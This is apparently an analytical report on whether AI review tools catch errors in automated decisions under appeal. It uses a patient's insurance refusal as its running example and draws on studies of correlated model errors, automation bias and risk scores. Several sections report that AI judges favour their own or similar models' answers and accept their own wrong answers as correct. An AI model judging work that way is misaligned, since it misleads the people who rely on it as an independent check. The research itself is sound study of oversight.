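The next model is an illustration with invented numbers. Take only the cases that the first system decided wrongly. The reviewer follows the tool with probability L. The tool repeats the original error with probability s. Left alone, the reviewer finds the error with probability h. Then

catch rate = (1 − L)h + L(1 − s)

Suppose a reviewer would catch 70% of the original errors without the tool (h = 0.7) and defers to the tool in 80% of cases (L = 0.8). If the tool repeats 90% of the original errors (s = 0.9), the catch rate falls to (0.2 × 0.7) + (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.22. If the tool repeats only 20% of them (s = 0.2), the catch rate rises to (0.2 × 0.7) + (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.78.

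Subtracting h from the formula leaves L × ((1 − s) − h), so the tool helps only if 1 − s is greater than h, meaning that it finds more of the first system's errors than the reviewer would find alone. A tool that finds 60% of them would lower this reviewer's catch rate from 70% to 62%. How much the reviewer defers, L, affects only the size of the gain or loss. The 0.8 used here for L is just a round number, and realistic values have to come from experiments with people.

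A tool can have a low overall error rate and a high s, though the two measures are easy to confuse. Suppose the first system gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and the tool gets 45 of those 50 wrong plus 5 others. The tool is 95% accurate, but s is 45/50, or 0.9. The 95% accuracy also gives the reviewer good reason to trust the tool.

In theory, more information never makes an ideal reasoner worse off. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) splits the effect of AI advice into the value of what the AI adds to the person's own knowledge, minus a penalty for using the advice badly. For someone who knew exactly when to trust the AI, the penalty would be zero. A sensible person can still end up worse off because of *correlation neglect*, which means treating two sources as independent when they draw on the same evidence.

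In one of their medical examples, a disease affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag means a 6.5% chance of disease, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If the second flag merely repeats the first, the chance is still 6.5%, and a doctor who takes it for confirmation will be far too confident. A reviewer who sees the first refusal and then a tool that agrees with it could make the same mistake about Ellen.

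Amin and colleagues find that when the person and the AI share little information, even a person with this bias benefits from the advice. With moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, but advice from a strong enough AI improves them. With high overlap, it is always better to let one of them decide alone than to have the AI advise the person.

The catch-rate model assumes that reviewers follow the tool equally often whether it is right or wrong. If they can tell when it is wrong, they lose less than the formula implies. The model also assumes that the tool doesn't affect h. A reviewer who has read "no physiotherapy documented" may search the file less carefully even after deciding to ignore the recommendation, and then the loss is greater than the formula implies.

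*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) points out that average accuracy can hide these effects. Suppose a tool is right on 90% of cases, and a reviewer working alone is right 80% of the time, whether or not the tool is right. With the tool, the reviewer is right on 85% of the cases the tool gets right and 35% of those it gets wrong. The reviewer's average is still 80%, so a before-and-after comparison would show no change. But for an appellant whose case the tool has misread, the chance of a correct decision has fallen from 80% to 35%.

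### Wrongful reversals

A reviewer could reach a catch rate of 100% by reversing everything, so the calculation must also include the *wrongful reversal rate*, the share of correct decisions under review that the reviewer reverses. Let w be the chance that the reviewer, working alone, reverses a correct decision, and t the chance that the tool recommends doing so. With the same deference L as before, the wrongful reversal rate is (1 − L)w + Lt, so the tool lowers it if t is less than w.

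A tool that closely resembles the first system does well on this measure because it rarely disagrees with the system. If w is 10% and t is 2%, the wrongful reversal rate falls from 10% to 3.6%. The table below compares this tool with a less similar one that has s = 0.2 and t = 10%. The last two columns show the number of wrong decisions per 100 appeals after the review.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Wrongful reversal rate | Still wrong, if 30 of 100 were wrong | Still wrong, if 5 of 100 were wrong |
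|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 70% | 10% | 16 | 11 |
| Uses a tool like the first system | 22% | 3.6% | 26 | 7 |
| Uses a less similar tool | 78% | 10% | 14 | 11 |
| Upholds everything | 0% | 0% | 30 | 5 |

The similar tool does serious damage if many appeals have merit. If few do, it appears to improve the reviewer when measured by total errors, but by that measure the best reviewer is one who upholds every decision without reading it. An organisation that believes its first decisions are nearly always right could therefore conclude from its total error count that rubber-stamping works, so the two rates need to be reported separately.

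Wrongful reversals are a problem when language models review each other. In one of Bui and Mai's comparisons, two models had each answered 803 of 1,000 questions correctly on their own. Each then reviewed a third model's answers, 786 of which were correct. One reviewer corrected 98 errors but made 122 correct answers wrong, a net loss of 24. The other corrected 93 errors and made only 66 correct answers wrong, a net gain of 27, so it finished with 51 more correct answers than the first reviewer.

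*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) reports a similar result. A model reviewing its own work caught more errors than any other reviewer in the study, the opposite of what one would expect from shared blind spots. But it also rejected 35% of the answers that were already correct, and accuracy did not significantly improve. A reviewer from a different model family caught fewer errors but produced the only significant gain in accuracy. The self-reviewer did little damage, largely because the model revising the answers did not act on 83% of its mistaken rejections. A reviewer on appeal can change the result, so there may be nobody to disregard their mistaken rejections.

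### When an accurate but dependent reviewer is better

An insurer could fairly object that independence is overrated. A tired reviewer who decides on instinct may well err independently of the system and still be useless, while one with a good tool might share some of the system's errors and still be right nearly all the time.

An accurate reviewer whose errors correlate with the first system's can be more useful than a careless reviewer whose errors are independent. Suppose the system errs on 10% of cases. A careless reviewer who errs on 40%, independently of the system, catches 60% of its errors and reverses 40% of its correct decisions. If an accurate reviewer errs on 5%, with an error correlation of 0.5, both the system and the reviewer are wrong on 3.8% of all cases. This reviewer therefore catches 62% of the system's errors and reverses only 1.4% of its correct decisions.

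The objection is strongest when the reviewer is much more accurate than the first system, because reviewers cannot share more errors than they make. If the system errs on 10% of cases and the reviewer on 3%, the reviewer misses at most 30% of the system's errors, which happens when all the reviewer's mistakes are on cases the system also got wrong. That reviewer is sure to catch more errors than any independent reviewer with an error rate above 30%. In general, a dependent reviewer is certain to catch more if their error rate divided by the system's is lower than the independent reviewer's error rate.

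This guarantee disappears if the reviewer is only about as accurate as the system. If each errs on 10% of cases, the reviewer could miss every error the system made. So the objection applies well to a specialist using an excellent tool to check a crude scoring system, but poorly to a reviewer who runs the same model again or a closely related one. As first systems improve, it also becomes harder for a reviewer to be more accurate than they are. If the system errs on only 3% of cases, a reviewer who also errs on 3% is not guaranteed to catch any of its errors.

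A less accurate second opinion can be worth having if it errs differently from the first. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) simulates a procedure in which a person and a machine judge a case separately and, if they disagree, a second person decides. When the two people's errors were highly correlated with each other but not with the machine's, the procedure could beat a majority vote of people, even though the machine was less accurate than they were. When people's errors were correlated with the machine's but not with each other's, the procedure never beat both the machine and the human majority. The paper calls this second pattern highly unlikely, but it seems less unlikely when the people have read the machine's summaries.

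### How many opinions an appeal contains

Ellen's case may pass through a first decision, an internal appeal and an external review. If all three reviewers refuse her, it seems likely that they are right. The French mathematician Condorcet formalized this idea in his *jury theorem*, published in 1785. If voters judge independently and all have the same better-than-even chance of being right, the reliability of a majority vote rises toward certainty as the group grows. For example, if three independent reviewers are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97.2% of the time.

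The theorem explains why agreement between reviewers is reassuring, and why it is less so when they share errors, even though an appeal is settled by the last decision and not by a vote. In the earlier example of two deciders with error rates of 10%, if their errors are independent and they agree, there is a 1.2% chance that both are wrong. With an error correlation of 0.6, this rises to 6.9%. The appellant can't tell from the agreement which situation they are in. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) makes this point about panels of AI advisers, whose unanimity looks the same whether they are all right or all wrong. Bui and Mai found an extreme case in 48 forecast reports on Singapore's electricity demand. Two ways of obtaining a figure agreed on 43 reports, and both were wrong on 35 of those.

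A simple formula converts correlated opinions into an *effective number* of independent ones. For k opinions with an average error correlation of φ, it is

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Two opinions with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 1.25 independent ones. Three are worth 1.36, and however many are added, the total never exceeds 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates that nine language models from seven families are worth about 2.2 independent ones. The formula works best when all the pairs are about equally correlated. It describes a panel's total information, so it doesn't give the share of errors an appeal would catch.

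Reviewers who never meet can still make correlated errors if they use the same tool. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) studies voters who follow an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judge for themselves, as in the catch-rate model. If the leader and the voters are equally competent and their private judgements are independent, the correlation between two voters is the square of that probability. Under these assumptions, if Ellen's internal and external reviewers consult the same tool and each follow it 80% of the time, their errors have a correlation of 0.64. The federal rules would still count the external reviewer as independent of the insurer.

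Reviewers' judgments can also be correlated because they read the same file. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), votes aren't necessarily statistically independent just because the voters don't influence each other. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that as a jury with shared evidence grows, its reliability approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading, and no higher. If 5% of files would mislead even an ideal reader, a very large panel working from the same files will still be wrong about 5% of the time.

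Extra reviewers can even make decisions less accurate on the hardest files. If each reviewer is right about only 40% of files with faint scans, a majority of three is right about 35%. Getting past this limit takes new evidence. Calling Ellen's physiotherapy clinic could help more than rereading page 212 ten times, and the right to add material to an appeal matters for the same reason.

### Why a different supplier may not be enough

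Buying the reviewer's tool from a different company probably helps, but the catch rate depends on s, which the choice of supplier alone does not determine.

Suppliers may train their models on much the same public text, so the models can learn the same mistaken rule or miss the same obscure one. Some suppliers build on a common base model or train on another model's outputs. Ghanem, who writes about software security, notes that two organisations can be technically, managerially and financially independent and still license the same model. In external review, an insurer that rotates cases among three review organisations would gain little statistical independence if all three used the same vendor's summariser.

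Ghanem also concedes that people share training and make correlated mistakes. He expects a person's errors to overlap less with a model's than another model's would, but thinks the overlap should be measured for each pair.

Even two models with nothing in common can make the same error if they receive the same defective input. If the second tool reads the first system's extracted text instead of the scanned pages, its different design won't help it find the physiotherapy letter, because the letter is missing from that text.

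A review can also fail because it lacks an outside standard. In a paper on AI code review, Zietsman (2026) argues that diversity and external grounding are "two separate conditions" and that a useful review needs both. A reviewing model from another developer may make different errors from the model that wrote the code. But without a description of what the code is supposed to do, it can only check the code for internal consistency.

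Zietsman tested this by planting errors in short programs and asking four AI models to find them, five times each, without a specification. One program had swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini found the error every time and the other three models never did, so using different models helped in that case. Another program broke the medical coding rule that a code for an external cause of injury can't be the principal diagnosis. All four models missed this error every time. Automated tests that encoded the correct rules caught every planted error.

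The experiments were very small, and as Zietsman acknowledges, whoever wrote the tests knew where the errors were. Two of the four models also came from the same family, and newer models may have learned the coding rule. But the distinction doesn't depend on these results, because any model without access to an insurer's unpublished policy would have the same difficulty.

In Ellen's appeal, the outside standard is the plan's wording and the clinic's records. A second model given only "criteria not met" and a summary can check whether the refusal sounds reasonable, and this one does. Both that model and the first system could find the mistake if they had the six-week rule and a readable record of eight weeks of treatment.

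## Tests on models: do similar systems make the same mistakes?

How much a reviewer's tool helps depends mainly on s, the share of the first system's errors that the tool repeats. The closest evidence comes from tests that compare the mistakes several language models make on the same questions.

### How often models share a wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyses three sets of answers. Two come from public leaderboards, which rank models on multiple-choice exam questions. The first covers 349 models on 12,032 questions from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and the second covers 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford project. For the third set, the researchers had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions. They rated 450 of the 1,800 pairings themselves for comparison.

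On the leaderboards, the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. On average, pairs matched 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, random choice would produce a match 13% of the time, and the average was 42%. One pair on Helm, from Google and the software company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. A buyer who chose one to check the other could not have known this from the suppliers' names.

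These percentages suggest that models' mistakes follow common patterns and are not just random. They are not estimates of s, though, because they don't measure how often the second model errs when the first one does. An appeal with two possible outcomes has only one wrong answer, so two deciders who are both wrong always agree.

Sharing a supplier predicted little of the overlap. It raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm, and among the CV raters the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. A shared base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 13 points more often than two average models.

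Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to mark the others' answers. Each marker gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It gave too little credit to more accurate models, because it marked down their correct answers to questions it had got wrong. In an appeal, accepting shared wrong answers lowers the catch rate, and marking down correct ones produces wrongful reversals. A reviewer's tool that is less accurate than the first system is therefore likely to flag some of that system's correct decisions as wrong.

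A rejected job applicant's second look often comes from another employer. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 employers advertising the same job, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If the employers all use the same model, they reject the same three-quarters. If they choose at random, an applicant has a 0.3% chance of being rejected by all 20. When the employers used a random assortment of language models, about 20% of applicants still got no interviews. Some of them may have been bad candidates for that job.

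A second simulation, in which each employer could hire only one person, gave less gloomy results. When all employers used the same model, applicants who found a job got one higher on their own list, because the people the model ranked highly could choose among several offers. Employers hired the best-rated people when they used the latest model from each supplier. Those models' ratings were more correlated than those of a random assortment of models, but in this simulation their greater accuracy outweighed that drawback.

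### Measuring similarity beyond chance

Two accurate models give the same answer most of the time simply because both are usually right. *Cohen's kappa*, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

This measure of agreement is 0 if the raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Researchers can apply it to models by sorting each model's answers into right and wrong. But two models that give different wrong answers then count as agreeing.

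Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) that counts only identical answers as agreement. It keeps the formula for kappa but changes what goes into it. For two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ on questions with n options, chance agreement becomes

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) ÷ (n − 1)

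If the models output a probability for each option, CAPA uses those probabilities, so it treats a model that rates "refuse" only slightly more likely than the alternatives differently from one that gives it a probability near 100%.

The table gives an invented example. Two models each decide 1,000 appeals by approving, refusing or asking for more evidence. Each gets 900 right. The agreement expected by chance is 82% for kappa and 81.5% for CAPA.

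| Pair | Both right | Both wrong, same answer | Both wrong, different answers | Same answer overall | Kappa (right or wrong) | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 810 | 5 | 5 | 81.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Shared errors, same answers | 860 | 60 | 0 | 92% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Shared errors, different answers | 860 | 0 | 60 | 86% | 0.56 | 0.24 |

The first pair agrees on 81.5% of cases and the second on 92%, a fairly small gap, but each model in the first pair is right in 90 of the 100 cases the other gets wrong, compared with only 40 in the second. The figure for the third pair is also 40, but the models' conflicting answers could at least prompt a reviewer to open the file. When there are only two possible outcomes, kappa and CAPA are identical, and if the two models are also equally accurate, both equal the error correlation r.

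Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether models are lenient towards similar models. They had 39 models answer each of 8,707 hard exam questions twice, once by choosing an option and once in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to nine other models acting as judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

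Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflects accuracy, since good models resemble good judges, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65 remained for every judge. In one example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and only 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the small Qwen model 41%. If the insurer had used the small Qwen model and the reviewer had checked its refusals with the large one, the reviewer would have had far too much confidence in them.

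Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of about the same ability from different developers, and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues' accuracy result is consistent with this. The pattern could be partly an artefact, because strong models miss few easy questions, so their remaining errors may cluster on questions that are tricky or have the wrong answer in the key. Goel and colleagues checked for difficulty and found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, but errors in the answer key are harder to rule out.

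Both studies used models that are several generations old, so the trend may have changed since. If it has continued, better models will make fewer wrong decisions, but when someone does receive a wrong decision, a second model will be less likely to detect the error.

### Do models prefer their own answers?

When a model acting as judge rates its own output too highly, researchers call this *self-preference*. Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models could recognise and favour their own output in tasks such as summarising news, according to *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026).

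However, a model's own answer may really be the best one, and later studies have tried to allow for this. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used three other models as "gold judges" of quality, though these may be biased too. A judge that can't solve a hard question may pick a bad answer whoever wrote it, so *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test of whether a judge picks its own bad answer more often than an equally bad one from a model of similar ability.

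The bias can disappear with controls like these. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten judges and at first found that they scored their own choices higher. The gap was explained by real differences in quality and by two judges that gave inflated ratings and didn't distinguish well between good and bad choices.

Ansari and colleagues still found self-preference in much newer models. They gave 620 questions from practising American doctors to eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The gap was nearly three places for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a third of a place for the smaller Qwen model.

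A simple count of wins would mislead, so it is important to compare the ranks that different judges give the same answer. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing ones, but the other judges also put it first overall, and it ranked its answers about one place higher than they did. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the average gap, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the questions used for that test. So an insurer could not solve the problem by hiding which model wrote the refusal. The models probably respond to something in the text, such as its style or line of reasoning.

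Doctors had not finished their blind review of the answers, so it is unclear whether a model or its seven rivals judged its answer more accurately. A model might also rank its own answer highly because a gap in its medical knowledge affected both the answer and the ranking. That would be a shared error more than favouritism, but the patient would be no better off.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied self-preference in 20 models. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), they found that more advanced models were no less biased and sometimes more so. In an appeal, this bias could hurt someone like Ellen if her surgeon's letter disagrees with a refusal written by the reviewer's own chatbot or by one built on the same model.

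### Running the same model again

An appeal depends on how a model handles wrong answers. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with six small open models and five sets of medical-image questions. Each model answered the questions and then, in a fresh session, judged whether its own answers were correct. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers as correct.

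Some of this was general leniency, so the researchers also had every model judge the others' wrong answers. After they adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, all six models were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high as for other models' errors. At those odds, a judge that accepts half of other models' errors would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

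Hiding the first answer did not help much. When the models solved the problem again without seeing their first answer, they repeated the original error, or made one compatible with it, in 79% of cases. A clerk who reruns Ellen's file through the insurer's system would be doing much the same. Because the second run starts without the first answer, it has a kind of informational independence, but it has almost no statistical independence.

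A narrower check worked better. The researchers had the model turn its disagreement with a second attempt into one specific question about the image, then answer that question without seeing either candidate answer. This caught 24% of the errors the model had previously accepted, but also overturned 12% of the correct answers. For Ellen's file, the equivalent might be to ask whether any page records physiotherapy sessions, and how many, instead of whether the refusal was right. That would still fail if the model couldn't read page 212.

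These models were small, most with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may well check images more reliably. But a larger model can show the same kind of dependence on text, as Yorke (2026) found in *Beyond accuracy*, a study of how public services should check AI output. Yorke set up OpenAI's GPT-4o in eight ways, varying the instructions, the examples and the form of the answer. Each version sorted 1,200 questions from MPs to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. Human coders had already sorted the same questions into those topics.

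The eight versions were 68% to 70% accurate against the human coding. They all gave the same label to 908 of the 1,199 questions with complete results, and 191 of those labels differed from the human one. If eight versions with 70% accuracy erred independently, the chance of all eight being wrong on a given question would be about 1 in 15,000, so they would probably not have all been wrong on even one question. The human coders may have been wrong on some of the 191, since many questions touch on several topics. For example, a question about a women's refuge in financial trouble could count as crime or as social welfare. But this is unlikely to explain nearly all of the 191.

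The default version was 79% accurate on questions where all eight versions agreed and only about 40% accurate on the rest, so unanimity helped to identify easier questions. But a vendor who ran a case through eight settings and reported eight votes for refusal would be presenting something much closer to one opinion than to eight.

Yorke also ran the default version five times with nothing changed, and any two runs disagreed on an average of 2.8% of labels. So a rerun will occasionally reverse a decision by chance, but will usually repeat it, right or wrong.

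### Switching to a different model

Using a different model reduces the overlap in errors, but estimates of how much vary with the task. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images. The correlation between models' errors averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families, and all 17 together were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

If a first system and a reviewer's tool each erred on 10% of cases, these correlations would mean, under the joint-error formula, that a tool from the same family would repeat 70 of every 100 errors the first system made, and a tool from another family would repeat 58. The tool from another family would therefore get the right answer for 12 more of every 100 people the first system got wrong, but it would still repeat most of the errors.

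*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 hard science questions. GPT-4.1 shared wrong answers with two of the Claude models significantly more often than chance. The result for the third, Claude Opus 4.7, fell just short of significance, with only 12 questions that both models got wrong. All four models missed the same six questions. When asked repeatedly, the models gave their shared wrong answers fairly consistently, so a reviewer could not have spotted these errors by checking whether the answers changed.

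In an appeal, the second model usually checks an existing decision rather than answering the question from scratch. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested something closer to this. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each containing five planted errors, and several models then looked for the errors. Two reviews by Claude, in separate fresh sessions, found 43% of them, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 57%.

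But that combination did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4 did, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from mixing suppliers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from Google, was no better at finding errors than Claude was when checking its own work. An organisation that buys a cheap outside model for independence could therefore end up with a worse check than it had before.

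Song also measured how much the findings of two reviews overlapped. When the same model did both reviews, 52% of the errors found by at least one review appeared in both, compared with 37% to 46% when different models did them. These figures are fairly tentative because Song works alone and excluded one set of baseline results after failing to confirm that they were unedited model output.

Systems built on the same supplier's model can also make different mistakes. In Zietsman's small experiments with planted bugs, Amazon's coding assistant, which ran on a version of Claude, missed an error in the check digit for ship identification numbers in all five attempts, while Anthropic's own Claude found it every time. Zietsman suspects that Amazon's further training narrowed what the model knew. The errors differed only because one system had become worse, so it adds nothing to a review that already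 includes the better model.

This evidence supports using a different model for the review if it is at least as good as the first, and testing that particular pair of models on cases like those they will handle. It gives much less support to a rule that only requires a different supplier.

### How an appeal differs from a test

Most of these tests used questions with one agreed answer. But an appeal may depend on whether eight weeks at a small clinic count as physiotherapy under the plan, and two competent reviewers could disagree about that without either making a mistake. Multiple-choice questions also supply the possible wrong answers, which may lead different models to choose the same wrong answer. In free text, their errors might vary more, or they might give the same plausible but wrong reason for a refusal.

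The tests also compare language models with each other, but the decision under appeal may come from another kind of system, such as a credit score like SCHUFA's or a program that counts lease violations. These systems have their own typical mistakes, and a language model reading the file might share few of them. The overlap found in these studies would then be too high an estimate, but the real overlap could be higher if both systems work from the same misread file.

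The errors in appeals also differ from those in the tests, because researchers count every error a model makes, while people appeal against the ones they notice and can argue about. A second model may catch these more easily, since the person appealing can point to exactly what is wrong, for example when she knows she had the treatment in question.

Appellants can also send new evidence, whereas the two models in a typical test see the same question. In another of his experiments, Zietsman had to remove descriptions of the rule each program should follow, because the reviewing model could find the error by comparing the program with its description. Ellen's clinic letter could similarly help a reviewing model find an error in the decision she is appealing.

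A tool that changes its answer in response to new material could also reverse decisions wrongly. Song cites earlier research showing that language models adjust their output to what users seem to want, so a confident letter might change a tool's answer even if the treatment it describes never happened. To test this, researchers would have to add true and false letters to the same files and see which ones changed the answer.

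## Experiments with human reviewers

Experiments with people can measure how often reviewers follow the tool and how many errors they would find without it, which are the other inputs to the catch-rate model. The experiment closest to an appeal concerns debt cases in Los Angeles.

### Reviewing default judgments

When someone is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, the creditor can ask an American court for a default judgment, which is a win without a hearing. Court attorneys in Los Angeles check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements in about four minutes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to a company that buys old debts. The court should have refused judgment in 4% of the cases because of serious defects, and should have awarded less in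 another 10%. In 32%, it should have required the company to correct errors before granting judgment.

The researchers then built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It checks a case file against seven requirements, recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each, and links to the passages it relies on. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, gave the assistant to a randomly chosen group, and had everyone review 12 cases in up to ten minutes each.

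Averaged over the seven requirements, unaided students were right 88% of the time, the assistant alone 93%, and students using the assistant 94%. The one-point difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Students using the assistant were also about 26% faster. They gained most on requirements where they had to search many pages for one fact, a task similar to finding a physiotherapy letter on page 212. For example, accuracy on the date of the debtor's last payment rose from 78% to 88%.

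The court had approved all of these cases, so each defect was an error in the first decision. The results therefore show how often reviewers caught errors and how often they wrongly reversed decisions.

| Kind of defect | Defects | Catch rate, unaided | Catch rate, with assistant | Wrongful reversals, unaided | Wrongful reversals, with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should have stopped the judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% | 18% | 9% |
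| Should have reduced the amount | 18 | 61% | 94% | 7% | 9% |
| Needed corrected papers | 44 | 86% | 89% | 31% | 18% |

The numbers of defects are small. In the first row, the students with the assistant found nine defects and those without it found eight. The only large gain in catch rate is in the second row, where the count went from 11 to 17. Otherwise the assistant mainly stopped students from rejecting cases that were in order.

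Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the AI assistant's mistakes, which occurred on roughly 100 of about 1,400 checks. The students were clearly not just copying the assistant, because they made about 90 errors in total, and at least a few dozen of those must have come on checks where it was right.

For each wrong recommendation, the researchers compared two students who had reviewed the same case, one with the assistant and one without. They counted the case as over-reliance if the student with the assistant accepted the mistake and the other answered correctly. This leaves out cases that both students got wrong, which seems fair, since the assistant can't have caused an error that would have happened anyway. But the method uses one student's answer to estimate what another would have done, so it is reliable only over many cases. By this count, over-reliance affected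 few cases, though students without the assistant generally did slightly better on the checks it got wrong.

In the same experiment, AI help raised accuracy overall but lowered it somewhat where the AI was wrong. It is unclear how far this result applies to appeals. The students were looking for reasons to overturn an approval, while a reviewer on appeal usually looks for reasons to overturn a refusal. Nobody had complained or pointed to an error. The software also marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied when time ran out, which may have made slow, unaided students look worse at finding defects. Court staff had made the first decisions without the assistant, so it was never used to check its own work.

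The links to the file may largely explain why the students caught most of the mistakes. A reviewer can check a quoted date in seconds. But a tool that reports "no physiotherapy documented" has no passage to link to, so the reviewer can only check that claim by reading the file.

### When the advice is wrong

Researchers have also planted errors in AI advice to see how people respond, mostly in studies of doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73.3%,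 compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

If the whole loss fell on the three altered cases, the gap between the groups on those cases was about 28 points. Looking at the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of the doctors did so, according to the medical digest NEJM Clinician. The training evidently didn't protect them. However, the comparison group received correct advice and no group worked without AI, so the trial shows how much worse doctors did with wrong advice than with correct advice. Deciding whether a reviewer should have a tool at all requires comparing wrong advice with no advice.

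*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes a study that compared the accuracy of 223 health professionals with and without AI advice. Correct advice helped them a great deal, but wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were alone.

The largest drop comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and the most experienced radiologists' fell from 82% to 46%. Few real products would be wrong that often, but the run of correct answers at the start is realistic.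 A similar run would give the reviewer of Ellen's file good reason to trust the tool even when it was wrong.

Asking the tool to explain its recommendations may not help. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when the recommendations came with visual explanations.

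### Judges and officials

Judges seem to defer much less than doctors do, at least to risk scores. Dozens of American jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that uses a defendant's age and criminal record to rate the risk that they will miss court or commit a new offence. In 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomised whether the judge saw the resulting bail recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports, from interim data, that seeing the recommendation raised agreement between judge and formula from about 70% to 75%, with no significant change in how often the judge was right. Following the formula every time would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, mainly because it would have set cash bail for more people who didn't need it.

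A second trial, in Utah, is a little more like an appeal because the judges decided from paper files, with no hearing and no argument from either side. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports decisions in 9,855 cases. The judges were much harsher than the formula. When it recommended release without cash bail, seeing the recommendation raised the judges' rate of agreement from about 20% to about 28%.

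These results are consistent with *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, which concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. A judge who rarely defers to the tool has little to gain or lose from it. But a risk score is only a number, and judges may respond differently to a fluent page of reasoning about the case.

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. One received a generative AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, another received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third took only the general course. Judges mostly used JudgeGPT to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting. In districts with a typical share of judges who had both the assistant and the specific training, courts resolved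 6.3% more cases per year, and appeal rates fell slightly. The increase in resolved cases is encouraging, but the fall in appeals is weaker evidence of fewer errors, because people may appeal less often when a judgment is better written, even if it is wrong.

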